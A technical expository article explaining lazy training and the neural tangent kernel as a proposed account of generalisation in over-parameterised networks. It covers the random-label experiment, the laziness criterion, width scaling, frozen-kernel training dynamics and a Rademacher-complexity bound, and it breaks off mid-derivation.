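# Lazy training and closeness to initialisation as an explanation of generalisation in over-parameterised networks

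## The generalisation puzzle and the argument from closeness to initialisation

In lazy training, a neural network fits its training data while its parameters barely move from their random starting values. Theorists described this in 2018 in networks with far more parameters than training examples, and some thought it might help answer the older question of why such large networks predict well on data outside the training set. On this account, a network that stays near its starting point behaves like a linear model, training leads it to the solution nearest that point, and that solution tends to predict well.

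A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It passes an input, such as the pixels of an image, through layers of units ("neurons"). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to it. The output might be a score for each possible label. Training means choosing the parameters so that the outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. A loss function measures the mismatch, for instance by adding up the squared differences between the outputs and those answers. If the squared loss is zero, the network fits every example exactly.

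The usual training method is gradient descent. It starts from random parameter values, the initialisation. At each step the computer works out the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small distance the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all parameters, L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. If the loss as a function of the parameters were shaped like a single bowl, small enough steps would lead to the bottom. A neural network's loss is not shaped this way, so gradient descent could stall at a poor setting, but in practice it regularly reaches a near-perfect fit.

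### Why classical statistics expected overfitting

A network is over-parameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than training examples, so that many parameter settings fit the data exactly. Classical statistics gave reasons to doubt that such models would generalise, that is, predict accurately on new data.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the theory behind this distrust. A model class is the set of all functions that a method can return. For a neural network, these are all the functions that some setting of the weights produces. The capacity of a class measures how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. Straight lines that separate two groups of points have low capacity, quadratic curves have more, and polynomials of unlimited degree have infinite capacity. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that if the capacity is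 finite, training error on a large enough random sample is a reliable guide to error on new data from the same source, for every function in the class at once. The smaller the capacity, the fewer examples this takes. If the capacity is infinite, the guarantee no longer holds.

In practice, choosing a class involved a trade-off, because a class that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large also fits the noise in the sample, which is called overfitting. Users of large models therefore added regularisation, a penalty that favours simpler functions at the expense of some fit. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to capacity (the curves sin(ax), with the single parameter a, have infinite capacity), but the capacity of neural networks does grow with the number of weights. An over-parameterised network that fitted noisy data perfectly therefore looked like a textbook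 case of overfitting. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) note in *Deep learning* that most classical texts give the rule of thumb that such a model will predict badly.

The theorem does not strictly imply that rule. It guarantees generalisation for low-capacity classes, but does not show that high-capacity classes must fail to generalise.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, turned the puzzle into a simple test. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again. The random labels bear no relation to the images, so the second task has nothing to learn. These are the results without explicit regularisation; random guessing scores 10%.

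| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

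All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning of settings.

Only the labels changed between the two runs; the architecture, size and optimiser stayed the same. An explanation based only on these fixed factors, such as capacity, would therefore imply the same generalisation in both cases, so it must be wrong or incomplete. The experiment also rules out low effective capacity, the idea that SGD reaches only a small, simple part of what the network could express, because SGD did reach functions that memorise pure noise. Regularisation explains little of the generalisation either. Random cropping of the images together with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the Inception network's test accuracy from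 85.75% to 89.05%, which is useful, but the network already generalised well without them.

Noisy labels make the puzzle harder. Suppose even the best possible rule would get 5% of cases wrong. A network with zero training error then has a true error of at least 5%, however many examples it is trained on, so no theorem can guarantee that the gap between the two errors shrinks to zero. Sterkenburg and colleagues also describe "double descent", a pattern that Belkin and others reported under that name in 2019. As models grow, test error falls, rises up to the point where the model can just fit the training data, and then falls again.

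### Five steps from closeness to good predictions

When many parameter settings fit the data equally well, the quality of the predictions depends on which one training finds. Zhang and colleagues suspected that SGD itself favours some of these settings over others. This bias is usually called implicit regularisation because it comes from the algorithm rather than from a term in the loss. The argument from closeness to initialisation makes this idea specific.

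1. Settings that fit the data lie close to the starting point. In a wide network the random starting weights largely cancel one another in the output, while small coordinated changes across many neurons add up, as Li and Liang explain in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (2018).
2. Gradient descent reaches one of these settings. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) contains a proof that, if the loss is well behaved in a small neighbourhood of the start, gradient descent converges to a global minimum at nearly the smallest possible distance, by a nearly direct route.
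3. Near the starting point the network is almost linear in its parameters. For small changes, f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀), where θ₀ is the initialisation. The right-hand side is the linearised model, and the derivatives in ∇f(x; θ₀), one per parameter, are its tangent features. The model is still a curved function of the input x.
4. The nearest solution of a linear problem is simple in a precise sense: among all exact fits it has the smallest displacement, which is the Euclidean distance between the trained parameters and the initialisation. Mathematicians call it the minimum-norm solution.
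5. Simple solutions predict well.

A problem with two parameters and one training example shows why gradient descent on a linear model ends at the exact fit nearest its starting point. If the example has features 1 and 2 and target 5, every pair of parameters (a, b) with a + 2b = 5 fits it exactly. At each step, gradient descent from (0, 0) changes a and b in the ratio of the features, 1 to 2, so it moves in a straight line to (1, 2). That point is about 2.24 from the start, closer than any other exact fit; (5, 0) is 5 away. The same result holds with more examples, because the parameters move only in directions supplied by the examples' features and never in a direction that leaves the predictions on those examples unchanged. Real networks are only approximately linear, but *The Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the weights of a wide network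 with one hidden layer end close to where those of its linearised model would.

The linearised model can also be described with a kernel, a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Fang, Dong and Zhang, 2020) defines the kernel as an inner product, which multiplies the two inputs' lists of features entry by entry and adds up the results. A kernel method predicts the answer for a new input as a weighted sum over the training examples, giving more weight to those whose kernel value with the new input is higher.

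The inner product of two inputs' tangent features is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output on the other. If two photographs of cats have a large kernel value, a step that raises the "cat" score of one also raises the other's. While the network stays close to its linearised model, this kernel hardly changes, so training amounts to a kernel method with a kernel fixed at initialisation.

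The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a simple solution will predict well. Zhang and colleagues gave a counterexample in the linear case by fitting MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with the minimum-norm solution of a kernel method. On raw pixels, the solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform raised the norm to 390 and lowered the error to 0.6%. A norm is small or large only relative to a choice of features, and better features can come with a larger norm. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that the classical theorems link good prediction to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and say they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. A defender of the argument can answer that functions of small norm themselves form a limited class, to which classical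 bounds apply. But that helps only if the true labels allow a solution of small norm, which depends on the data and does not follow from closeness to initialisation.

### How the idea took shape

Researchers had known since the 1990s that untrained networks are easier to analyse when they have infinitely many hidden units. In May 2018, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler extended this to training in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the neural tangent kernel no longer depends on the random draw of the weights and stays constant throughout training. They cited the random-label paradox as one of their motives, and observed that kernel methods also memorise noise and still predict well.

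Proofs for networks of finite width followed within months. In October 2018, Du, Poczós and colleagues showed in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that gradient descent brings a sufficiently wide two-layer network to zero training loss while every neuron's weight vector stays close to its initial value. In November, *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* extended the zero-loss result to deeper networks.

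Chizat, Oyallon and Bach introduced the term "lazy training" in December 2018, in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Any smooth model and its linearised version follow similar paths at the beginning of training. They called training "lazy" when the two paths remain close until the end, and they attributed this behaviour more to the scale of the model's output than to the number of parameters. In the opposite regime, called feature-learning or "rich", the tangent features change substantially.

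### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

Discussions of lazy training easily conflate three claims: that networks can be trained this way, that networks trained this way can generalise, and that the networks people use in practice generalise because they are trained this way.

The 2018 theorems prove that sufficiently wide networks can be trained lazily, but they do not establish how those networks perform on new data. The theorem of Du and colleagues requires the labels to be bounded but not meaningful, so it covers random labels as well as true ones. Their own experiment used 1,000 random points with random labels drawn from a normal distribution, and the largest movement of any weight vector still shrank as the network grew wider. A network can therefore stay close to its initialisation without learning anything useful. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*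 states that its analysis concerns the training loss and leaves test loss as an open question.

Showing that lazily trained networks can generalise requires either an assumption about the data or a measurement on test examples. Li and Liang assumed that each class consists of several clusters of inputs, that clusters from different classes lie at least a distance δ apart, and that each cluster is small compared with δ. They proved that SGD, starting from random weights, then finds a network near its initialisation with a small error on new data. The number of examples needed depends on the number of classes and clusters, the separation and the target error, but not on the input dimension. If the network is wide enough, SGD can also make it fit arbitrary labels, so the same kind of network can both generalise on structured data and fit random labels, as in the random-label puzzle. The result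 applies to two-layer networks in which only the hidden layer is trained, on data much more cleanly clustered than most photographs.

No theorem of this sort can show that practical networks succeed because of lazy training. That would require evidence that they stay close to their linearised models during training and that the linearised models predict about as well. Chizat and colleagues studied convolutional networks, the standard type for images, and judged it unlikely that laziness explains the successes of deep learning. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note that linearised models reproduce phenomena such as double descent, but miss feature learning and often predict that a real network needs more examples than it does. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a new task, may be an exception. Simon and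 colleagues cite recent evidence that it takes place in a nearly linear regime, though it starts from a trained network rather than a random one.

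## Why a network can fit its data while its parameters barely move

Lazy training is possible when a network's outputs respond strongly to its parameters and this response changes little as the parameters move. The strong response lets a small parameter change fit the data, and the linearised model stays accurate during that change because the response is nearly constant. Both properties of the response depend on derivatives that can be computed at initialisation.

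### The linearised model and its error

Let f(θ) stand for the list of a network's outputs on all the training examples, and y for the list of targets. Taylor's theorem splits the outputs at any parameter setting θ into three parts:

f(θ) = f(θ₀) + Φ(θ − θ₀) + e(θ)

The table Φ holds the tangent features, with one row per training output and one column per parameter. The first two terms make up the linearised model, and e(θ) is its error. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) bounds the size of this error by C‖θ − θ₀‖², where ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the displacement and C is the greatest rate at which the tangent features change per unit of displacement. Halving the displacement halves the linear term but cuts the bound on the error to a quarter, so the linear term dominates over short enough distances.

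A two-layer network shows what the linearisation freezes. With m hidden neurons, its output for an input x is

f(x) = c · Σⱼ bⱼ σ(aⱼ·x)

where aⱼ are the weights coming into neuron j, bⱼ is the weight going out of it, σ is the non-linear function and c is a normalising constant. The tangent feature for bⱼ is cσ(aⱼ·x), and the features for aⱼ are c·bⱼσ′(aⱼ·x)x. The linearised model keeps all of these at their random initial values and only adjusts how much each one counts. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For ReLU, σ′ is 1 if the neuron is active on x and 0 if it is not, so linearising a ReLU network fixes which neurons are active on which inputs.

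### The laziness criterion

Chizat and colleagues derived a test for laziness from a single small gradient step at the initialisation. With learning rate η, the step lowers the loss L by a fraction of about η‖∇L‖²/L. It changes the first derivatives of the outputs, Df, by a fraction of at most η‖∇L‖·‖D²f‖/‖Df‖, where D²f stands for the second derivatives. Training is lazy when the loss falls by a much larger fraction than the derivatives change. For the squared loss, this holds if

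κ = ‖y − f(θ₀)‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖² ≪ 1

The blog post *Understanding the Neural Tangent Kernel* reaches the same formula by estimating distances. To fit the data, the outputs must change by ‖y − f(θ₀)‖. They change by about ‖Df‖ per unit of parameter movement, so the parameters need to move a distance of roughly ‖y − f(θ₀)‖/‖Df‖. The first derivatives change at a rate of ‖D²f‖, so their total change is roughly that distance times ‖D²f‖. Dividing by ‖Df‖ gives the relative change κ, which estimates the fraction by which the tangent features will have changed by the time the network fits its data. The first derivative is squared in the formula because a larger derivative both shortens the distance the parameters must move and makes a given change in the derivative proportionally smaller.

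A small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary. It can also be misleading when outputs respond unevenly, because ‖Df‖ measures only the response in the steepest direction. If some combination of outputs responds weakly, the parameters must move further than κ indicates. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a condition that accounts for the weakest response, measured by s, the smallest singular value of Φ. Let d be the displacement the linearised model needs for an exact fit. If 4Cd/s is at most 1, the real network has an exact fit close to the linearised one. The proof shows that some correction to the linearised solution cancels its error. The condition keeps the possible corrections inside a fixed ball, and a fixed-point theorem then guarantees that one of them works.

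### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has one parameter w and one training example. Its output is f(w) = α(w² − 1), where α is the output scale. Training starts at w = 1, where the output is zero for any α, and the target is 1. The model fits the target exactly at w = √(1 + 1/α). The slope of the output, 2αw, is 2α at the start, and the second derivative is 2α everywhere. Since the initial error is 1, the criterion is 1 · 2α/(2α)² = 1/(2α). The linearised model, 2α(w − 1), reaches the target at w = 1 + 1/(2α).

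| | α = 1 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion κ | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Exact fit | w = 1.414 | w = 1.00499 |
| Fit of the linearised model | w = 1.5 | w = 1.00500 |
| Real output at the linearised fit | 1.25 | 1.0025 |
| Slope at the start | 2 | 200 |
| Slope at the exact fit | 2.83 | 201 |
| Relative change in slope | 41% | 0.5% |

At α = 1 the slope rises by 41% during training, so a straight line drawn at the start overshoots the target by a quarter. At α = 100 the slope hardly changes. The neural tangent kernel, which here is the square of the slope, doubles from 4 to 8 at α = 1 and rises by 1% at α = 100.

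A large α shortens the piece of the curve w² − 1 that training uses, and a short piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight. The curve as a whole keeps the same shape.

With a small output scale α, the model cannot fit a target of −2. At α = 1 its output cannot go below −1, so gradient descent moves w to 0, where the output's slope is zero, and stops there with the loss still above zero. The linearised model's output has no lower bound, so it fits the target exactly. At α = 100 the real model also fits the target, at w = 0.990.

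### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Chizat and colleagues proved that this behaviour is general among smooth models whose first derivatives do not change abruptly, which strictly excludes ReLU networks. Their theorems apply to gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and the loss is divided by α², where α is the output scale. Without this division, the gradients would grow with α and gradient descent would need smaller steps to compensate.

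Suppose the output is zero at initialisation and training runs for a fixed time. Then the parameters move a distance of order 1/α. The outputs of the real and linearised models differ by order 1/α, and their parameters differ by order 1/α². These results do not require a convex loss. Under gradient flow, the parameters can travel no further than the square root of the product of the training time and the initial loss, and dividing the loss by α² makes this limit proportional to 1/α. Since the parameters stay close to their initial values, the tangent features change little, and the two models follow nearly the same equation.

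The constants in this result can grow exponentially with training time. For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues found slower growth. After the equivalent of K gradient steps, the gap in outputs is at most roughly K²κ times the initial distance to the targets.

A further theorem guarantees that training reaches a global minimum. It requires a strongly convex loss, such as the squared loss, an initial output close to zero, a large enough α, and tangent features of full rank. Full rank means that no training output's row of features is a combination of the other rows, so the linearised model can fit any set of labels. This requires at least as many parameters as training outputs. Under these conditions the distance to the targets shrinks exponentially, and, if the initial output is exactly zero, the 1/α bounds hold for all time. The proof uses a ball around the initialisation in which the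 weakest response keeps at least half its initial strength. While the parameters are inside this ball, the error shrinks exponentially, so they travel a finite total distance proportional to 1/α. For large enough α, that distance is smaller than the ball's radius, so the parameters never leave it.

In the one-parameter example, this theorem guarantees convergence for α above 16, and Misiakiewicz and Montanari's condition guarantees a nearby fit for α of 2 or more. Gradient descent also finds the solution at α = 1, so these conditions are sufficient but do not mark where training starts to fail.

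A model with too few parameters for full rank can still train lazily, but it may end at a local minimum, with a better solution further away. Fitting arbitrary labels therefore requires over-parameterisation, while laziness depends on scale.

The agreement also extends to inputs outside the training set, provided the model's derivatives are bounded there. A lazily trained network therefore predicts about as well as its linearised model, whose accuracy depends on the kernel solution and the data.

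Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is not strongly convex. It compares the correct label with class probabilities computed from the outputs. If the label gives one class a probability of exactly 1, no finite output fits it perfectly, so the outputs keep growing and the parameters eventually leave the region where the linearised model is accurate. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, proved that wide networks stay lazy if training either penalises the squared displacement of the parameters or uses soft labels, which give every class some probability. With two classes and a target of 0.9, a perfect fit needs a difference of only about 2.2 between the two outputs.

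### Large outputs and large initial weights

The most direct way to make a model lazy is to multiply its output by a large α. The first and second derivatives both grow in proportion to α. Since κ has the second derivatives in its numerator and the square of the first derivatives in its denominator, it falls as 1/α. This works for smooth models of any width, but the initial output must stay small, because otherwise the scaling would also increase the distance to the targets. One way to keep it small is to subtract a frozen copy of the initial network. Another, which Chizat and colleagues used in their two-layer experiments, is to create neurons in pairs with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so that their contributions cancel at the start.

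Large initial weights have the same effect as a large output scale. In a ReLU network with q layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output by λ^q. Doubling the initial weights acts like an output scale of 4 in a two-layer network and 32 in a five-layer one, provided the initial output stays bounded.

Chizat and colleagues illustrated this by training a network of 20 neurons on 15 two-dimensional examples labelled by a network of three neurons. When the initial weights were small, the 20 neurons moved until they lined up with those three, but with large initial weights they hardly moved and did not line up. The training loss was close to zero in both cases.

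### Width and the 1/√m normalisation

Wide networks become lazy even if nobody sets a large output scale, and the two-layer network above shows why. Suppose its initial weights are random with mean zero and typical size 1, and the targets are also of size 1.

- The initial output is a sum of m random terms that partly cancel, so its size is about c√m. Its distance to the targets is at most about c√m + 1.
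- Each weight's derivative has size about c. The squares of these derivatives over all m neurons add up to about mc².
- Second derivatives link only weights that belong to the same neuron. They do not build up across neurons, so their overall size stays at about c.

Putting these into the criterion gives

κ ≈ (c√m + 1) · c/(mc²) = 1/√m + 1/(mc)

which has the same form as the bound that Chizat and colleagues proved. The usual choice is c = 1/√m, because it keeps the initial output at the same size for every width. Both terms then equal 1/√m, so κ is about 0.2 for 100 neurons and 0.02 for 10,000.

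Jacot and colleagues point out that this normalisation greatly reduces the influence of each weight on the output. They compared the kernels of networks with 500 and 10,000 neurons per layer. After 200 training steps, the narrower network's kernel had visibly grown, while the wider network's had stayed almost fixed.

In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved that the largest gap during training between the outputs of a network of any depth and those of its linearised model shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons per layer. The theorem assumes the squared loss, a learning rate below a critical value and a limiting kernel that satisfies the full-rank condition. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with the squared loss, closely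 followed its linearised model. The gap grew with the number of training examples and shrank with width, so a width that is large enough for a few hundred examples may be too small for millions.

### Why the 1/m normalisation avoids the lazy regime

If c is 1/m instead of 1/√m, the second term of the criterion is 1 at any width, because each neuron has to move further to fit the data. When c is 1/√m, a coordinated shift of size Δ in all m neurons changes the output by about m · Δ/√m = Δ√m, so shifts of 1/√m are enough to fit a target of size 1. When c is 1/m, the same shift changes the output by only Δ, so every neuron has to move by an amount comparable to its initial weights.

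This is the mean-field normalisation. As the width grows, training approaches the solution of an equation that describes how the whole population of neurons moves through the space of possible weights. The tangent features change as the neurons move, so the limit is not a linear model.

The lazy and mean-field cases are two points on one scale. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks*, write the normalisation as α/m, where α = √m gives the lazy case and α = 1 the mean-field case. Li, Luo and Zhou (2024), in *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint*, found a similar boundary in deep networks with smooth non-linear functions. Training is lazy if the initial scale of the output function grows as any positive power of the width. That power is one half under the usual normalisation and zero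 in the mean-field case, where lazy training is no longer guaranteed.

Chizat and colleagues attribute lazy training to scale, but *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) argues that the transition to linearity is not due to a choice of scaling, since certain wide networks become linear within a ball of any fixed radius around the initialisation. The two positions are compatible, because width makes the network nearly linear inside the ball and the normalisation determines whether training stays there. Under a 1/m normalisation, the parameters must move a distance of about √m to fit the data, so they leave any fixed ball once the network is wide enough.

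Chizat and colleagues note that the usual 1/√m initialisation is essentially mandatory in very wide networks with more than two layers and independent zero-centred weights, because gradients would otherwise explode or vanish at the start of training. They therefore accept that standard networks become lazy as their width grows without limit. Training settings also matter. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) attributes the regime to the relationship between initialisation scale, learning rate and width.

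### Ways of measuring how far a network moves

"Barely move" can refer to the change in each weight, the total displacement, or the displacement divided by the size of the initial weights, and these can behave very differently. The table gives their rough orders of magnitude for the two-layer network with m = 10,000, leaving out constant factors.

| | 1/√m normalisation | 1/m normalisation |
|---|---|---|
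| Movement of each neuron's weights | 0.01 | 1 |
| Total displacement | 1 | 100 |
| Length of the initial weight vector | 100 | 100 |
| Displacement relative to that length | 0.01 | 1 |

With a 1/√m output scale, widening the network reduces each weight's movement and the relative displacement, but the total displacement stays at about 1 because more weights move. A larger output scale reduces all three measures. Training can therefore be lazy even if the total displacement does not shrink with width.

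The layers of a deep network can also move by different relative amounts. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of width n on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the first and last weight matrices fell as 1/√n, while in the matrices between hidden layers it fell as 1/n. A matrix between two hidden layers holds n² weights, so each weight needs to change less.

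Displacement also depends on how the network is parameterised. Writing a weight w as u/100 gives the same function with a parameter 100 times larger, and the measured distances grow accordingly. Measuring the change in the tangent features directly is safer for comparing networks. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) uses the cosine distance between the current features and those at initialisation, which is zero if their direction has not changed. In a one-hidden-layer network trained with added noise, this distance became substantial, which is evidence against lazy training in that case. For ReLU networks, Chizat and colleagues measured the share of neuron activations that were the same before and after training. A share near 100% is a strong sign that the network is close to its linearised model.

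Training can also be kernel-like when individual weights move far. Chen and colleagues studied gradient descent with added noise and weight decay, both of which push individual weights far from their starting values. They proved that, for a large enough α, the loss of an infinitely wide two-layer network still falls exponentially to a small remaining level, as it would with a fixed kernel. The distribution of the neurons' weights stays close to its initialisation. If two neurons swapped weights, each would move far, but the collection of neurons and the function it computes would be unchanged.

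Adding layers to a residual network can make each layer closer to linear in its parameters. Each layer in such a network adds a small correction to a running representation of the input. Suppose there are D layers and each correction is multiplied by D^(−a). For corrections made of two weight matrices, *MuCon* (2026) calculates that the non-linear part of a layer's update is about D^(a−1) times the size of the linear part. With a = ½, this ratio is 0.1 at 100 layers and keeps falling as layers are added. With a = 1, it stays at about 1, so the layers do not become linear in their parameters.

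*Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) describes a result by Chizat for values of a between ½ and 1. As the depth grows, the displacement of each layer's parameters tends to zero and each layer becomes linear in its parameters. The features can still change, unlike in the neural tangent kernel regime, because each of the D layers changes the representation by about 1/D, and these changes can add up to a large one.

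## What the linearised network learns and when it predicts well

While training stays lazy, the tangent features keep their initial values, and the n-by-n matrix K determines how the network learns from n training examples. The entry of K for examples i and j is the neural tangent kernel of those two inputs, so K = ΦΦᵀ, where Φ is the table of tangent features. Because K stays fixed, the training problem has an exact solution, and that solution determines which labels the network fits quickly, how far its parameters move to fit them and what it predicts for new inputs.

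### Training with a frozen kernel

Take half the sum of squared errors as the loss and train by gradient flow. If f lists the current outputs on the training examples and y the targets, the parameters move at the rate dθ/dt = −Φᵀ(f − y). The linearised outputs change at Φ times that rate, so

d(f − y)/dt = −K(f − y)

This is a linear differential equation with constant coefficients. Its solution is

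f(t) − y = e^(−Kt) (f(0) − y)

The eigenvectors of K make this formula easier to read. An eigenvector is a pattern of values, one per training example, that K multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue λ. If the error has this pattern, training shrinks it by the factor e^(−λt). Any other error is a sum of such patterns, each of which shrinks at its own rate. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the training error goes to zero whatever the labels are.

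A real network's kernel changes slightly during training. *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization in Underparameterized Neural Networks* (Bowman and Montúfar, 2022) bounds the resulting departure from the frozen-kernel solution. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the departure in the error, as a fraction of the initial error, is at most the largest change in the kernel matrix divided by λ. If the matrix changes by 0.05, this bound is about 3% for an eigenvalue of 1.5 and 10% for an eigenvalue of 0.5. For an eigenvalue of 0.05 it is 100%, which is too loose to be useful. The frozen-kernel solution is therefore most reliable for the patterns the network learns fastest.

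The same calculation gives the output for a new input x. Let k(x) list the kernel values between x and each training input, f₀(x) be the network's initial output at x, and f₀ the list of its initial outputs on the training inputs. Lee and colleagues derived the output at every moment of training. After infinitely long training it is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f₀]

The first term is kernel regression without a penalty. It sums the kernel values between x and the training inputs, using the weights K⁻¹y, which make it fit the training data exactly. Kernel ridge regression adds a penalty δ by replacing K with K + δI, where I is the identity matrix, and its fit is no longer exact.

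The term in brackets is the part of the random initial function that kernel regression cannot reconstruct from its values at the training inputs. It is zero at those inputs and can be large far from them, so it adds a random error to the predictions of a single network. The initial output averages to zero over random draws of the weights, so the average prediction of many very wide networks, trained from independent random starts, approaches plain kernel regression. The rest of this section assumes that the initial output is exactly zero, which also removes the term.

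### The smallest displacement

Adding up all the parameter movements during training gives a total of

θ − θ₀ = ΦᵀK⁻¹y

The squared length of this vector is yᵀK⁻¹ΦΦᵀK⁻¹y, which simplifies to yᵀK⁻¹y. As in the earlier problem with one training example, this displacement gives the exact fit nearest the start. Any other exact fit adds a nonzero vector u with Φu = 0. This u is perpendicular to ΦᵀK⁻¹y, so it lengthens the displacement.

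The distance from initialisation that training minimises depends on the step sizes. Misiakiewicz and Montanari allow a different step size for each group of parameters. Gradient flow then ends at the exact fit with the smallest weighted sum of squared movements, where each group's weight is inversely proportional to its step size. If one layer's step size is four times another's, its squared movement counts a quarter as much, and the network can end at a different function than it would with equal step sizes.

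Written in terms of the eigenvectors vᵢ, each of length 1, and their eigenvalues λᵢ, the squared displacement is

yᵀK⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)² / λᵢ

The number (vᵢ·y)² measures how much of the label pattern lies along eigenvector i. When the labels lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, the network fits them quickly and with little change to its weights.

### An example with two training points

Suppose there are two training examples, and each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, so K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The tangent features of the two examples are vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees. The eigenvectors of K are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.5, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.5.

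| | Labels (1, 1) | Labels (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared displacement yᵀK⁻¹y | 1.33 | 4 |
| Displacement | 1.15 | 2 |
| Time for the error to fall to 1% | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| Weights K⁻¹y on the two examples | 0.67 and 0.67 | 2 and −2 |
| Prediction for a new input with kernel values 0.9 and 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A step that raises the output on one example by 1 also raises the output on the other by 0.5. When both labels are 1, a step on either example also moves the other's output towards its label. When the labels are opposite, each step cancels half of the other's effect, so fitting takes three times as long as with equal labels and the parameters move further. The predictor also puts larger weights on the kernel values, which makes its predictions more sensitive to small differences in them.

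The gap between the displacements needed for equal and opposite labels widens as the two inputs become more alike. With a kernel value of 0.98 between the inputs, equal labels need a displacement of 1.005 and opposite labels need 10. Marreddy and Liu (2026) used this two-point case in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* to explain why real labels can usually be fitted with a small displacement. If similar inputs have similar labels, the difference between the labels shrinks along with the angle between the inputs. The squared label component along the small-eigenvalue direction then falls as the square of the eigenvalue, faster than the eigenvalue itself, so its contribution to the squared displacement vanishes. This does not hold for random labels, because two nearly identical photographs can receive opposite labels.

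### From displacement to a bound on test error

If the displacement is at most W, the linearised model can produce only functions of the form φ(x)·b, where φ(x) lists the tangent features of x and b is a vector of length at most W. Because this limits the class of functions that training can return, a classical bound applies.

Rademacher complexity measures how well such a class of functions can fit pure noise. Each of the n training inputs gets a random label, +1 or −1 with equal probability. A function's score is the average, over the inputs, of its output times the label. The Rademacher complexity is the highest score in the class, averaged over all possible labellings. A class containing a single function has complexity 0, and a class that can match every possible labelling with outputs of +1 and −1 has complexity at least 1.

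For the linear class, the calculation is short. Given the random labels εᵢ, the sum of εᵢφ(xᵢ)·b over the examples equals b·S, where S = Σᵢ εᵢφ(xᵢ). The best b points in the direction of S and has length W, so the highest sum is W times the length of S. The squared length of S contains a product for every pair of examples. Products of different examples cancel on average, because the coin tosses are independent, and what remains is the sum of the squared feature norms ‖φ(xᵢ)‖². If B is the largest feature norm, this sum is at most nB², so the average length of S is at most B√n. Dividing by n gives

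Rademacher complexity ≤ W·B/√n

A standard theorem uses the Rademacher complexity to bound the loss on new data. If the loss stays between 0 and 1 and never changes by more than the output does, then with high probability its average on new data exceeds its average on the training data by at most twice the Rademacher complexity, plus a term of order 1/√n that allows for an unrepresentative sample. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound, so a model with a billion parameters has the same guarantee as a small model with the same W·B.

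The theorem applies to a class chosen before seeing the data, but W = √(yᵀK⁻¹y) depends on the labels. Hadiji (2023), in *Theoretical Principles of Deep Learning*, describes the usual fix, which is to choose a grid of radii in advance, apply the theorem to all of them at once, and use the smallest radius that contains the solution. This adds only a logarithmic term to the bound.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, carried the argument through for an actual network. They studied a two-layer ReLU network with the usual 1/√m normalisation, trained only its hidden layer, and assumed inputs of length 1 and labels between −1 and 1. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel value of two inputs with inner product u is u(π − arccos u)/2π. An input's kernel value with itself is ½, because on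 average half of the neurons are active on it, so B = 1/√2. Twice W·B/√n then becomes

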